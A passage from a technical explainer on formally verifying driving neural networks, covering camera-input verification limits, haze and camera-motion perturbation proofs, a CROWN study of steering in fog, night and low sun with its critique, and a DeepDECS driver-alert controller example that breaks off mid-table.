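A better test would leave out one driver at a time. The engineer would build the regions from the other 16 drivers, count how many of the omitted driver's inputs fall inside them, and repeat this for all 17. The engineer would also report the result separately for slow drivers, because the points without a region are unlikely to be a random sample. Label-guided k-means tends to isolate points where fast and slow drivers are mixed, which is where the network is most likely to label a slow driver "fast".

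## Why camera networks are harder

Every input to the takeover predictor is a measurement with a physical meaning, such as a speed or a distance to the lane edge. An engineer can therefore describe a range of driving situations as a box. A network that views the road through a camera receives only brightness values, usually three for each pixel. This causes three problems. Nobody can define most road situations in terms of pixels, a box of pixel values poorly describes what a camera produces, and camera networks are much larger. Researchers have found workarounds for each problem, but each workaround requires a new assumption.

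### No formula for a pedestrian

A pedestrian can appear anywhere in an image, at any size, in any clothes and half hidden behind a parked car. Nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true when a pedestrian is present and false otherwise, and a car that had one could use it instead of the network.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues faced this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020) with a network that suggests where a car should drive next. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends sharply right, but they considered it practically impossible to write "the road bends sharply right" as constraints on pixels.

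Engineers therefore usually settle for checking local robustness around an image that a person has labelled. Only that label connects the check to what the image shows, and it applies to one image. As with the takeover predictor, the network's output can be stable and still be wrong.

An experiment in *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network's label can stay the same even when the image no longer contains any evidence for it. The researchers trained networks to recognise seven German speed-limit signs, then added haze to the test images until each was a single solid colour. As the haze thickened, the accuracy of their two best networks fell for six of the signs. It hardly changed for the seventh, because both networks gave the solid-colour image that sign's label. A robustness proof for this sign could therefore succeed even at a level of haze where nobody could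 see a sign.

### Pixel boxes and real images

Pixel values usually run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. Verification benchmarks often use a pixel box with an ε between 1/255 and 8/255, where 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Such a box covers faint noise but not the same street at night, when the pixels of a white wall might drop from 0.8 to 0.1.

A much larger box doesn't help. With ε = 0.5, the box around any image contains a grey image in which every pixel value is 0.5. The box around a stop sign therefore overlaps the box around an empty road, so no network can give one label to everything in the first box and a different label to everything in the second. Cheng and colleagues note that a query over all possible pixel values always produces counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic, such as images without texture.

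An example with two pixels shows why the box is the wrong shape. Suppose their values are 0.2 and 0.8, and white haze moves each halfway to 1, giving 0.6 and 0.9. A box around the original values needs ε = 0.4 to include this result. But it then also includes 0.6 and 0.4, which haze can't produce because it never makes the darker pixel the lighter one. In an image with thousands of pixels, nearly all of the box consists of combinations that haze can't produce.

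Changes in viewpoint are even harder to describe with a box of allowed pixel values. If the camera turns slightly, the edge of a black and white sign moves, and a pixel on the edge can change from black to white. Wear causes a similar problem, since a scratch on the lens may completely change a few pixels and leave the rest unchanged.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

The takeover predictor has 50 hidden neurons and 1,211 parameters (weights and biases). According to Cheng and colleagues, networks that turn camera images into driving suggestions can have millions of neurons. Alpamayo 1, a driving model that Nvidia released for research in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters. Nvidia expects developers to use it to train smaller models for cars, but a model a hundredth of its size would still have 100 million parameters.

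The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, is in that range. VGG16, an older classifier of everyday photographs, has 138 million parameters. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the image networks, as Ladner and colleagues report:

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
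| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every query about VGG16, but in some of those queries only one pixel could change, which probably leaves most neurons with a known phase. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 queries unsolved.

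Larger images also make verification harder. Most of these networks take images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller, whereas a driving camera can have millions of pixels. The Collins Aerospace network comes closest, with 1.2 million input values, and all six queries about it ended in counterexamples. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, although the organisers allowed up to eight minutes per query.

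### Haze, brightness and contrast

DeepCert replaces the pixel box with a much smaller set of images. Its authors include John Grese and Corina Pasareanu, who also analysed the takeover predictor. If x is a pixel's original value, C is the colour of the haze and t is its density from 0 to 1, the new value is

x′ = (1 − t)x + tC

Since x and C are fixed, x′ is a linear function of t, so Marabou can accept the formula as a constraint. The query has only one free input, t, however many pixels the image has. An UNSAT answer applies to every density from zero up to the chosen limit.

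The team also wrote formulas for contrast and blur, but used them only for testing. The contrast formula divides by 1 − t, and the blur weights follow a bell curve, so neither formula is linear in t.

Paterson and colleagues applied Marabou to two small ReLU networks with accuracies of 82% and 85%, using 30 images of one speed-limit sign. They searched for the smallest haze density, and the smallest pixel box, that changed the label. The results for three of the images were:

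| Image | Network 1A, pixel box | Network 1A, haze | Network 1B, pixel box | Network 1B, haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.623 | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.006 | 0.752 |

A haze density of 0.451 changes a pixel by 0.23 if its value was 0.5 away from the haze colour. That is more than 100 times the pixel radius for the same image and network, so a network that worst-case noise can easily fool may still withstand thick haze. The two measures can also rank the networks differently. For image 4, network 1B has three times the pixel radius of network 1A but tolerates less haze.

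For these 30 images, Marabou found the same haze limits as ordinary testing did. A proof can still be worth the effort, because testing can miss errors. For one picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, testing put the limit at 0.365, but Marabou found a wrong label at 0.0723. The label was still wrong at 0.15 and correct again at 0.18. Testing missed this because it used bisection, starting at a density of 0.5. The label was wrong there and right at 0.25, so the search never went below 0.25.

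The new assumption is that the formula describes real haze. The formula applies the same density to every pixel, but real haze hides distant objects more than near ones. A uniform density is reasonable for a close-up of one sign, but much less reasonable for a view of a whole road, as in the steering proofs in the next section.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) uses Marabou in a similar way on a larger network, an Airbus prototype with about 8,000 ReLUs, 160 times as many as the takeover predictor. The network classifies greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels as aircraft, vehicles, people or "nothing there", with an accuracy of 85.3%. The team put an extra layer in front of the network to change the brightness or contrast of the image. It changes brightness by adding the same amount to every pixel, and contrast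 by multiplying each pixel's difference from an average value by the same factor.

All the contrast queries, which have one free input, finished. Queries that combined brightness with independent noise in each pixel were harder, and the analysis of 48 of the 1,145 images did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per image.

The network was considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness. A noise box of size 0.1 includes the case where every pixel is brightened by 0.1, so a network can never withstand more noise than brightness change on this scale. The informative part of the result is therefore the size of the gap between the two.

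Both this classifier and DeepCert's sign networks receive an image already centred on one object, so a proof about them doesn't show whether the car or aircraft would have found that object.

### Moving the camera

When a camera turns or moves, the image of a flat surface changes according to a formula called a homography. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how each pixel's value depends on the camera's position and angle. For example, one pixel near the edge of a traffic sign changes from black to white and then to grey as the camera turns.

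A verifier can't use such a curve directly, so the method encloses it between straight lines. It samples the curve at several angles and draws lines close to the samples. It then uses the curve's maximum slope to calculate how far to move the lines so that they are guaranteed to enclose the whole curve. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.5 at both 0° and 1° and can change by at most 0.2 per degree, its value can't exceed 0.6 between those angles, so a line at 0.6 is a safe upper bound.

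The team tested networks from earlier competitions on 100 images from each of three datasets, using three rotations of up to 5° and three shifts of up to 1 metre. Depending on the motion, they could prove that the label stayed the same for 5% to 73% of handwritten digits and 7% to 83% of CIFAR-10 images. For traffic signs, the figure was 0% for all six motions.

This doesn't mean that every sign image fails, because the verifier timed out on 178 traffic-sign queries, and the straight lines also allow some images that no camera movement would produce. But the competition's verifiers found no proofs for this kind of network either. Moving the camera leaves black borders in the image, and filling them with reflected parts of the image made no difference.

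Durand and colleagues also examined a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify 16% of its test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, but only 1% for rotations of 1°.

The formula assumes that the scene is flat, nothing blocks the view as the camera moves, and the lens distortion is known. These assumptions suit road signs and lane markings better than pedestrians or parked cars. If the camera only rotates, the formula also holds for scenes that aren't flat.

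Another approach uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of the scene instead of assuming it is flat. VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark has 100 such queries about images of indoor rooms. α,β-CROWN proved 93 and found counterexamples to six, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. However, the organisers say the camera typically moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025°, far less than a moving car vibrates.

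### Generated images as the input region

A generative model is a network that turns a few numbers into a realistic image. Engineers can connect its output to the input of the network they want to check and verify the two as one network. The free inputs are then the generator's numbers, so the query covers every image the generator can produce from a chosen range of those numbers.

In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator produces an image of a vehicle ahead. One input sets the distance to that vehicle and four others vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and for each query the verifier must determine whether the estimate can differ too much from the input distance. The specification also has some physical meaning, because distance is now an input. α,β-CROWN proved the property for eight of the 21 queries and found counterexamples for 12. The combined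 networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

The LinearizeNN queries, which Marabou solved in 2024, also work this way. They concern a network that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. The four free inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that change the scenery.

These proofs assume that the generator can draw every relevant image the real camera might record, and that each image matches the requested conditions. If the generator has never learned to draw a motorcycle, the proof doesn't cover motorcycles. If it draws a car 12 metres away when the requested distance is 10, a counterexample may result from the generator's error. In the benchmark with the vehicle ahead, the generator and the network that estimates the distance were trained together, so they may share mistakes.

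### Starting from an inner layer

Cheng and colleagues avoid pixels by verifying only the last few layers of a network. These layers are much smaller than the whole network, and their values tend to represent general features of the scene.

The team first trains a small extra network, called a characteriser, on images that people have labelled. It uses the values in one of these layers to detect whether the road bends sharply to the right. The verifier then searches for values in that layer for which the characteriser detects a sharp right bend and the main network's output is to steer far to the left. If there are none, the property holds wherever the characteriser is correct.

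The query also needs limits on the layer's values. The team took these from the values that occurred on the training images, because limits calculated from all possible pixel values would be valid but would let in unrealistic images again. If one neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the query uses that range. Separate ranges for each neuron often allowed too many combinations of values, so the team sometimes also recorded the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof doesn't apply to an image that produces a value outside the recorded limits, so a monitor has to check every image while the car is driving and give a warning when this happens.

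Cheng and colleagues tried this on an Audi network that suggests the car's next position and direction, using images from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. They proved that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, which is a much more likely mistake. They suspect that the network itself is at fault.

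For some properties, the team couldn't train a useful characteriser. The one for detecting vehicles in the neighbouring lanes did hardly better than chance, probably because the network had already discarded that information. This is a serious limit for safety work. If a network fails to detect pedestrians, its last layers may contain no information about them, and engineers then can't even state a property about pedestrians this way.

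The new assumption is that the characteriser is right. The team also considers cases where it is sometimes wrong. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend but the characteriser outputs "no". The proof leaves out such images, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaved safely on all the training images that the characteriser missed.

This figure can be misleading when the situation is rare. Suppose 2% of images show a sharp right-hand bend and the characteriser misses a quarter of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, even though the proof doesn't cover a quarter of the images that show the bend.

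### Object detectors, segmentation and transformers

Most of the networks so far give one label to a whole image. A car also needs object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, vehicle, person and so on.

VNN-COMP includes a simplified version of YOLO, a family of object detectors. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in total. Verifiers must prove that at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence after small changes to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This property can hold even if the other 844 boxes report objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake for no reason.

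*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that supports an unusually wide range of networks, including ones for segmentation, video and three-dimensional scans. It represents a region as a star set, the set of images made by adding adjustable amounts of several fixed changes to a central image, with linear limits on the amounts. DeepCert's haze is a simple example with one fixed change, the difference between the haze colour and the original image.

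On four-frame videos of handwritten digits, NNV3 proved robustness for seven out of ten samples and couldn't decide the other three. For larger networks, including the small YOLO detector and segmentation networks for lung X-rays, Tumlin and colleagues use a statistical method instead. It runs the network on random inputs from the region and estimates a set that contains nearly all the outputs. With 9,230 samples per property, they could be 99.9% confident that at least 99.9% of inputs drawn the same way would give outputs inside the set. If no output in that set breaks the property, NNV3 returns UNSAT.

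They checked three YOLO properties this way, and each took about two minutes. An UNSAT result from this method is weaker than one from Marabou, because up to 0.1% of inputs may still break the property. For a camera taking 30 images a second, that could be one image every 33 seconds. The guarantee also holds only if real disturbances follow the same distribution as the random samples. The three properties come from a set of 72, and α,β-CROWN found ordinary proofs for 66 of that set, so a network of this size doesn't necessarily require a statistical method.

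NNV3 doesn't yet support transformers, the design behind most large language models and many recent vision networks. Transformers are hard to verify because they multiply computed values by one another and apply softmax between layers, so case splits can't make them linear the way they do ReLU networks.

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each query allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255. The designers left out images that a basic method could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries, which may understate its success on typical images because of this selection.

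One other verifier, ACT, returned UNSAT for all 200. Those answers may be correct, since the designers had already removed the images with known counterexamples. But the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

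## Proofs about fog, night and low sun

A network that steers by camera has to cope with fog and darkness across a whole road, and DeepCert's uniform haze represents these conditions poorly. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes an attempt to prove that such networks keep steering properly in fog, at night and in low sun. Each network is end-to-end, meaning that it turns the camera image directly into a steering command. The attempt used the bound propagation method CROWN instead of Marabou, and all the evidence comes from the driving simulator CARLA.

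### Small networks that copy a larger one

The simulated car is a Tesla Model 3 travelling at a constant 20 mph. The network controls only the steering, which it adjusts five times a second. The team used a highway loop, driven in both directions, and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road with tighter bends. A conventional controller drove the car through the arterial's two intersections, and the team excluded these from all its measurements.

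The bounds are practical to compute only for small networks, but small networks are hard to train to drive well. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), an experience report, calls building verification-friendly driving networks an open problem. Ghalan and colleagues used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher first learned from a conventional controller. It then drove the route itself, and whenever it wandered, the controller added the right correction to the training data. The students also went through rounds of driving and correction, and only they had to pass verification.

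For each road, the team trained one student on clear images alone and another on a mixture of clear, fog, night and low-sun images:

| Road | Clear-trained student | Mixed-trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5,152 ReLUs | 15,456 ReLUs |
| Arterial | 50,944 ReLUs | 101,888 ReLUs |

The largest student is hardly smaller than the teacher, which has about 107,000 ReLUs. The arterial students needed larger images to pass the driving tests. When a student needed more capacity, the team widened its layers, because adding layers made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide for the same number of neurons.

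### A dial from clear to foggy

At each position along the road, CARLA rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. The team then blended the two images pixel by pixel:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_degraded − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the condition is at full strength. As with DeepCert's haze, the query has only one free input.

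The two images must come from exactly the same camera position, or their difference would include a change of viewpoint. The team therefore rejected a dataset of real roads that pairs images of clear and adverse conditions from separate drives. They also left out rain, because CARLA's rain has a random element that two fixed images can't represent.

Before settling on blends, the researchers tried a physical formula for fog. The images it produced matched CARLA's fog fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 in the road area. But they changed the network's output far more than CARLA's fog did, so the researchers abandoned the formula.

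A single bound for the whole range of s would be loose, so the team split the range into 16 sub-intervals, ran CROWN on each and kept the worst result. With only four sub-intervals, one bound was 1.07 times the limit. Tuning the slopes of the ReLU relaxations took far longer and made almost no difference.

### From lane width to a steering limit

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, including mirrors. A car in the middle of its lane therefore has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, to spare on each side.

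The next step is to find the steering error that would use up this space. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle Δδ, the car's heading is wrong by (v/L)Δδt after t seconds, where v is its speed and L its wheelbase. Multiplying this heading error by v gives the sideways speed, and adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives the distance from the lane centre:

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

With y = 0.668 metres, v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, Δδ is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the limit becomes 0.0120.

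The horizon T stands for how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. The team fitted T to the highway drives, using the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane, rather than deriving it from the car's mechanics. They kept the same value for the arterial road.

The limit is also inversely proportional to the square of the car's speed. The highway proofs are for a car travelling at 20 mph. At 60 mph, with the same horizon, the limit would fall to a ninth, or about 0.09 degrees.

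CROWN then bounds how far each condition can move the steering from the network's output on the clear image. It does this at every eighth steering step, so the positions are 1.6 seconds or about 14 metres apart, and the arterial has 133 of them. Ghalan and colleagues average the deviations over the lap and certify the network if the average is guaranteed to stay between −0.0120 and 0.0120, even when s takes a different value at every position. They first tested the single worst image, but this rejected networks that drove without trouble.

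### Results on the two roads

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The distances are the furthest that the car strayed from the lane centre, where 2.19 feet is the limit:

| Training | Condition | Highway driving | Highway proof | Arterial driving | Arterial proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Pass, 0.91 ft | Certified | Pass, 1.37 ft | Certified |
| Clear | Fog | Pass, 1.32 ft | Certified | Fail | Not certified |
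| Clear | Night | Fail | Not certified | Fail | Not certified |
| Clear | Low sun | Fail | Not certified | Fail | Not certified |
| Mixed | Clear | Pass, 0.39 ft | Certified | Pass, 1.30 ft | Certified |
| Mixed | Fog | Pass, 0.37 ft | Certified | Pass, 1.95 ft | Not certified |
| Mixed | Night | Pass, 0.85 ft | Certified | Pass, 1.00 ft | Not certified |
| Mixed | Low sun | Pass, 0.54 ft | Certified | Pass, 2.19 ft | Certified |

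The four certificates for clear conditions are trivial, as the team acknowledges, because they compare the clear image with itself. Of the other 12 verdicts, 10 agree with the driving, including all six on the highway. The highway agreement is weaker evidence because the team fitted the horizon there. But the fit didn't have to be precise, since the highway verdicts stay the same for any horizon within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end.

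On the arterial, the verification results are a poor guide to how well the mixed-trained network drove. It got a certificate for low sun, even though the car came within a few millimetres of failing, but not for night, when the car stayed closer to the lane centre than it did in clear conditions.

### Why two clean drives got no certificate

The mixed-trained arterial network failed the proof in fog and at night because the criterion lets the strength of each condition vary from one position to the next. Suppose a route has two positions and the limit on the average deviation is 1. Thin fog causes a deviation of 1.6 at the first position and 0.2 at the second, while thick fog causes 0.2 and 1.6. Either fog over the whole route gives an average of 0.9, which is within the limit, but thin fog at the first position and thick fog at the second give an average of 1.6, which exceeds it.

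For the real network, the team found no single strength that broke the limit, but it found patterns of varying strength that reached 1.179 times the limit in fog and −1.210 times at night (the minus sign means a bias in the other direction). Because these patterns break the limit, a tighter bound would not have helped prove that the network stays within it.

A pattern in which the strength changes every 14 metres to whatever is worst there is very unlikely, even though fog drifts in banks and street lamps break up the darkness. The simulator can't produce such a pattern, because it applies each condition evenly along the road. A more realistic requirement would allow any strength but keep it the same for the whole lap. The engineer could test this with the existing bounds by averaging them over the 133 positions separately for each of the 16 sub-intervals of s, and would certify the network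 if all 16 averages were within the limit.

The two refusals also depend on the horizon T, because the limit is proportional to 1/T². With a horizon of 1.65 seconds instead of 1.85, the limit would be 26% higher and neither pattern would exceed it, although CROWN's bounds might still exceed it. The highway verdicts would stay the same.

The average is a sum of separate terms, so the worst combination is the worst strength at each position. With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, finding it takes 1,330 runs of the network on stored images. Ghalan and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they stress that there are 10¹³³ combinations, more than anyone could drive or sample. CROWN's advantage is that it also covers the strengths between those ten.

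### Failures the criterion missed

The clear-trained arterial network left the lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Yet its average deviation was only 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 times the limit in full-strength low sun, so it met the criterion in both.

The deviation is largest at intermediate strengths. It peaks at 1.01 times the limit in fog, when s is 0.41, and at 1.87 times the limit in low sun, when s is 0.60. The fog result is marginal, since a horizon of 1.83 seconds would bring it under the limit. The team concludes that the failure was "between the test cases the whole time". But the intermediate images can't be why the car left the lane, because it drove those laps at full strength and never encountered them. CROWN rejected the right network, but for a reason unrelated to the crashes in the simulator.

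Something similar seems to have happened on the highway, where the network trained in clear conditions left the lane in low sun. The team found no single strength of the low-sun effect that broke the limit, only a pattern of strengths that varied along the road.

Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, although the team plans to. If the car left the lane in thin fog but not in thick fog, that would be good evidence that failures can occur between test cases.

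The averaging is a likelier reason for the missed failures. According to the derivation of the limit, an error of 0.0120 that lasts 1.85 seconds is enough to take the car to the edge of its lane. The criterion averages the error over 133 positions, or about three and a half minutes of driving. Suppose the steering is wrong by ten times the limit at five positions in a row, perhaps in one bend, and perfect everywhere else. The car would leave the lane, but the average error would be only 0.38 times the limit (50/133). Errors to the left and right can also cancel out, even if they are a kilometre apart.

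Averaging over a few seconds at a time would match the derivation better, but it would need images from positions much closer together, because the car covers only 16.5 metres in 1.85 seconds and the positions are 14 metres apart.

The limit also assumes that the car starts in the middle of its lane. In clear conditions, the clear-trained arterial network strayed by up to 1.37 feet, which leaves 0.82 feet, or 37%, of the 2.19-foot allowance. The criterion allows fog to add the full 2.19 feet because it measures only the extra deviation that fog causes.

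Finally, the proof covers only images from the sampled positions. If the car drifts sideways, its camera captures the road from a different position, and the network may steer even worse. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues address this gap in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* by using interval images. Each interval image represents all the views from a region of camera positions in a synthetic three-dimensional scene.

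CROWN therefore proves that a certain average stays within a certain range. The evidence that this average predicts lane keeping is the 12 comparisons in the table. Ten of them agree, but at least two of those ten agree for the wrong reason.

### Half a fog image is not half as much fog

Only the two ends of each blend are proper CARLA images. In uniform fog, each metre of air removes the same share of an object's remaining contrast. Suppose that full-strength fog leaves a distant lane marking with 1% of its contrast. Fog of half the density would leave it with 10%, because 10% of 10% is 1%. The blend at s = 0.5 leaves it with 50.5%, which makes the marking far easier to see. A nearby marking that keeps 81% of its contrast in the full fog would keep 90% in the half-density fog and 90.5% in the blend, so no single density of fog would match the blend at both distances.

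Blending a day image with a night image puts faint daylight and faint headlights in the same picture. No sun position would produce this image, because CARLA switches the headlights on only when the sun goes below the horizon. On the arterial, low sun puts the whole road in the shadow of the terrain. A gradually sinking sun would move the edge of that shadow across the road, whereas blending darkens the whole road at once.

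This weakens the results at intermediate strengths. A violation at s = 0.41 may not occur in any real fog, and a certificate for all s from 0 to 1 may not cover moderate fog. The team rejected its physical fog formula because the network steered differently in response to it, and the blends should be tested the same way. Engineers could render fog at several densities and compare the network's steering on those images with its steering on the blends. Ghalan and colleagues report no such comparison.

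Fog, night and low sun are also only a few of the things that can go wrong with an image. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) identified 38 categories of image change in earlier research, tested them on two driving-assistance systems, and found that every category exposed failures.

### Would another training run give the same result?

Each verdict in the table concerns one trained network, so the arterial results could have been bad luck. To check, Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed-trained networks for that road, with two widths and eight random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. The new networks drove 83 laps under a stricter pass mark, and none passed. Every network that reached the fog test failed it. Even the teacher strayed by 70% to 77% of the allowance in fog.

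The team concludes that the arterial road itself is harder than the highway. It has more straight sections, but its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 on the highway. The team also rules out network size and image resolution as explanations. Bends are a plausible cause, but two roads are too few to separate their effect from that of the roads' other differences.

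The 16 extra networks show how much driving depends on the seed, but they don't show the seed's effect on the proofs, which can be very large. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images for which α,β-CROWN could prove robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

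Choosing the seed with the most proofs doesn't reliably solve the problem. For digits, networks with more proofs on one half of the test images also tended to have more on the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311. These networks classify small images, so the figures may not carry over to steering. But a certificate for one steering network is no reason to trust a retrained version.

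### Other studies of driving by camera

None of the following studies repeats the steering experiment, so they can support or undermine only parts of its method.

Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving*, also examine networks that drive from camera images, but they consider changes too small for a person to notice. Their guarantees are probabilistic, whereas CROWN's bounds hold for every image in the set. A network could withstand imperceptible changes and fail in fog, or the reverse, so the two studies don't conflict. Imperceptible changes matter most if someone tampers with the image, while fog and darkness are part of ordinary driving.

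In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) replace the blend with a generative model trained on images from a driving simulator. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The researchers group the lists by each image's control action. α,β-CROWN then checks, for example, whether the network steers left for every image that the model can generate from the "left" group. This covers many scenes rather than one position at a time. By adding altered images to the training data, the researchers extend the check to changes in brightness, rotation and motion blur. However, a network that passes the check could still steer left too little to keep the car in its lane, and the proof doesn't cover real images that the model can't generate.

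The most informative comparison is with a braking system, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) study in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, varying the sun's altitude from 0° to 90°. They trained a small network, which they call a world model, to generate what the car's camera would see at a given distance, speed and sun altitude. They recorded 13,056 CARLA images on 240 drives at different sun altitudes and trained the model on 150 of those drives, so it learns intermediate conditions from actual renders instead of blends.

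The researchers then connected this model to the braking network and the equations of the car's motion, and asked whether the car always stops before it hits a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting conditions, up to 60 metres from the obstacle and up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells:

| Result | Cells |
|---|---|
| Proved safe | 4,677 |
| Collision found | 3,498 |
| Unresolved | 1,825 |

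This took 550 hours on a GPU, and the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells. Most of the collisions have little to do with the sun. The modelled car can brake at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so from 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. By that calculation, a collision is unavoidable in about 32% of the starting conditions, however good the network is.

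The braking proofs let the sun's altitude change at every step, 20 times a second, which is even less realistic than fog that changes every 14 metres. Many still succeed. They also address the outcome that matters, whether the car hits the obstacle, and need neither a fitted horizon nor an average over a lap. These results support turning a lighting condition into one input, but they don't support the steering criterion.

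These proofs depend on the world model instead. It generates images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and no proof shows that they match what a camera would record. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's original perception network, which estimates the distance, with a simpler one that was easier to verify.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) address the problem that made the physical fog formula fail, which is that a generated image can look right but make the network act differently. They train their image model partly on the controller's reactions, penalising it whenever a generated image and the real one lead to different actions. Their tests include a CARLA braking system. But the model generates only one image for each position and speed, so it can't represent fog, night or low sun.

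## From a network guarantee to a safe vehicle

A proof about the takeover predictor covers one label for one region of inputs. The predictor makes hundreds of decisions during a journey, and each one affects what the sensors measure next. If the car sounds an alert, the driver may look up, which would change the next eye-tracking data. A proof about the network alone doesn't cover the driver's response or show that the next input will fall inside a verified region.

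The chance of an error also grows with the number of checks. Suppose a system checks the driver every 4 seconds and is right 99.9% of the time. A 45-minute trip has 675 checks, so if errors are independent, there is a 49% chance of at least one error.

A wrong label may do no harm if the next check corrects it 4 seconds later. The car's safety therefore depends on the closed loop, in which the network, vehicle, driver and road affect one another over time. Engineers can analyse this loop by counting the network's mistakes on test data, proving which actions are safe for a moving car, or putting a statistical limit on perception errors.

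### How DeepDECS designs an alert controller

*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method the Safe-SCAD project used to keep drivers attentive. A network with DeepTake's architecture classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller then decides which of three alerts to switch on: a light, a sound or a vibration. The controller is conventional software, so established methods can predict how it will perform if the engineer knows how often the network is wrong.

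The method has four steps:

1. Apply one or more yes/no checks to every input in a test set, and split the set by the results. Two checks give up to four groups.
2. For each group, build a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often inputs of each true class receive each label.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities and put them into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.
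4. Search for controllers that keep the expected risk and nuisance of a trip within set limits.

The probability that an input of class k receives label k′ with check result v is

p(k, k′, v) = (class-k inputs with label k′ and result v) / (all class-k inputs)

The checks are useful because the controller can see their results while the car is driving, whereas it never sees the driver's true state.

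### A worked confusion matrix

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 inputs from attentive drivers and 200 from inattentive ones, and there is one check:

| True state | Check | Labelled "attentive" | Labelled "inattentive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | passed | 850 | 30 |
| Attentive | failed | 70 | 50 |
| Inattentive | passed | 10 | 130 |
| Inattentive | failed | 25 | 35 |

Dividing by the class total of 200 gives an inattentive driver a 5% chance (10/200) of being labelled "attentive" with a passed check and a 12.5% chance (25/200) of getting that label with a failed one.

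The Markov chain also needs to include how drivers behave. Suppose an attentive driver has a 1% chance of becoming inattentive before the next check. An inattentive driver has a 50% chance of recovering if an alert is on and a 5% chance otherwise. Each check that finds the driver inattentive adds 4 to the risk score, as in DeepDECS. Over 675 checks, three possible policies give these results:

| When the car gives an alert | Inattentive drivers alerted per check | Expected risk | False alerts |
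|---|---|---|---|
| Label "inattentive" and check passed | 65% | 77 | 20 |
| Label "inattentive" | 82.5% | 63 | 53 |
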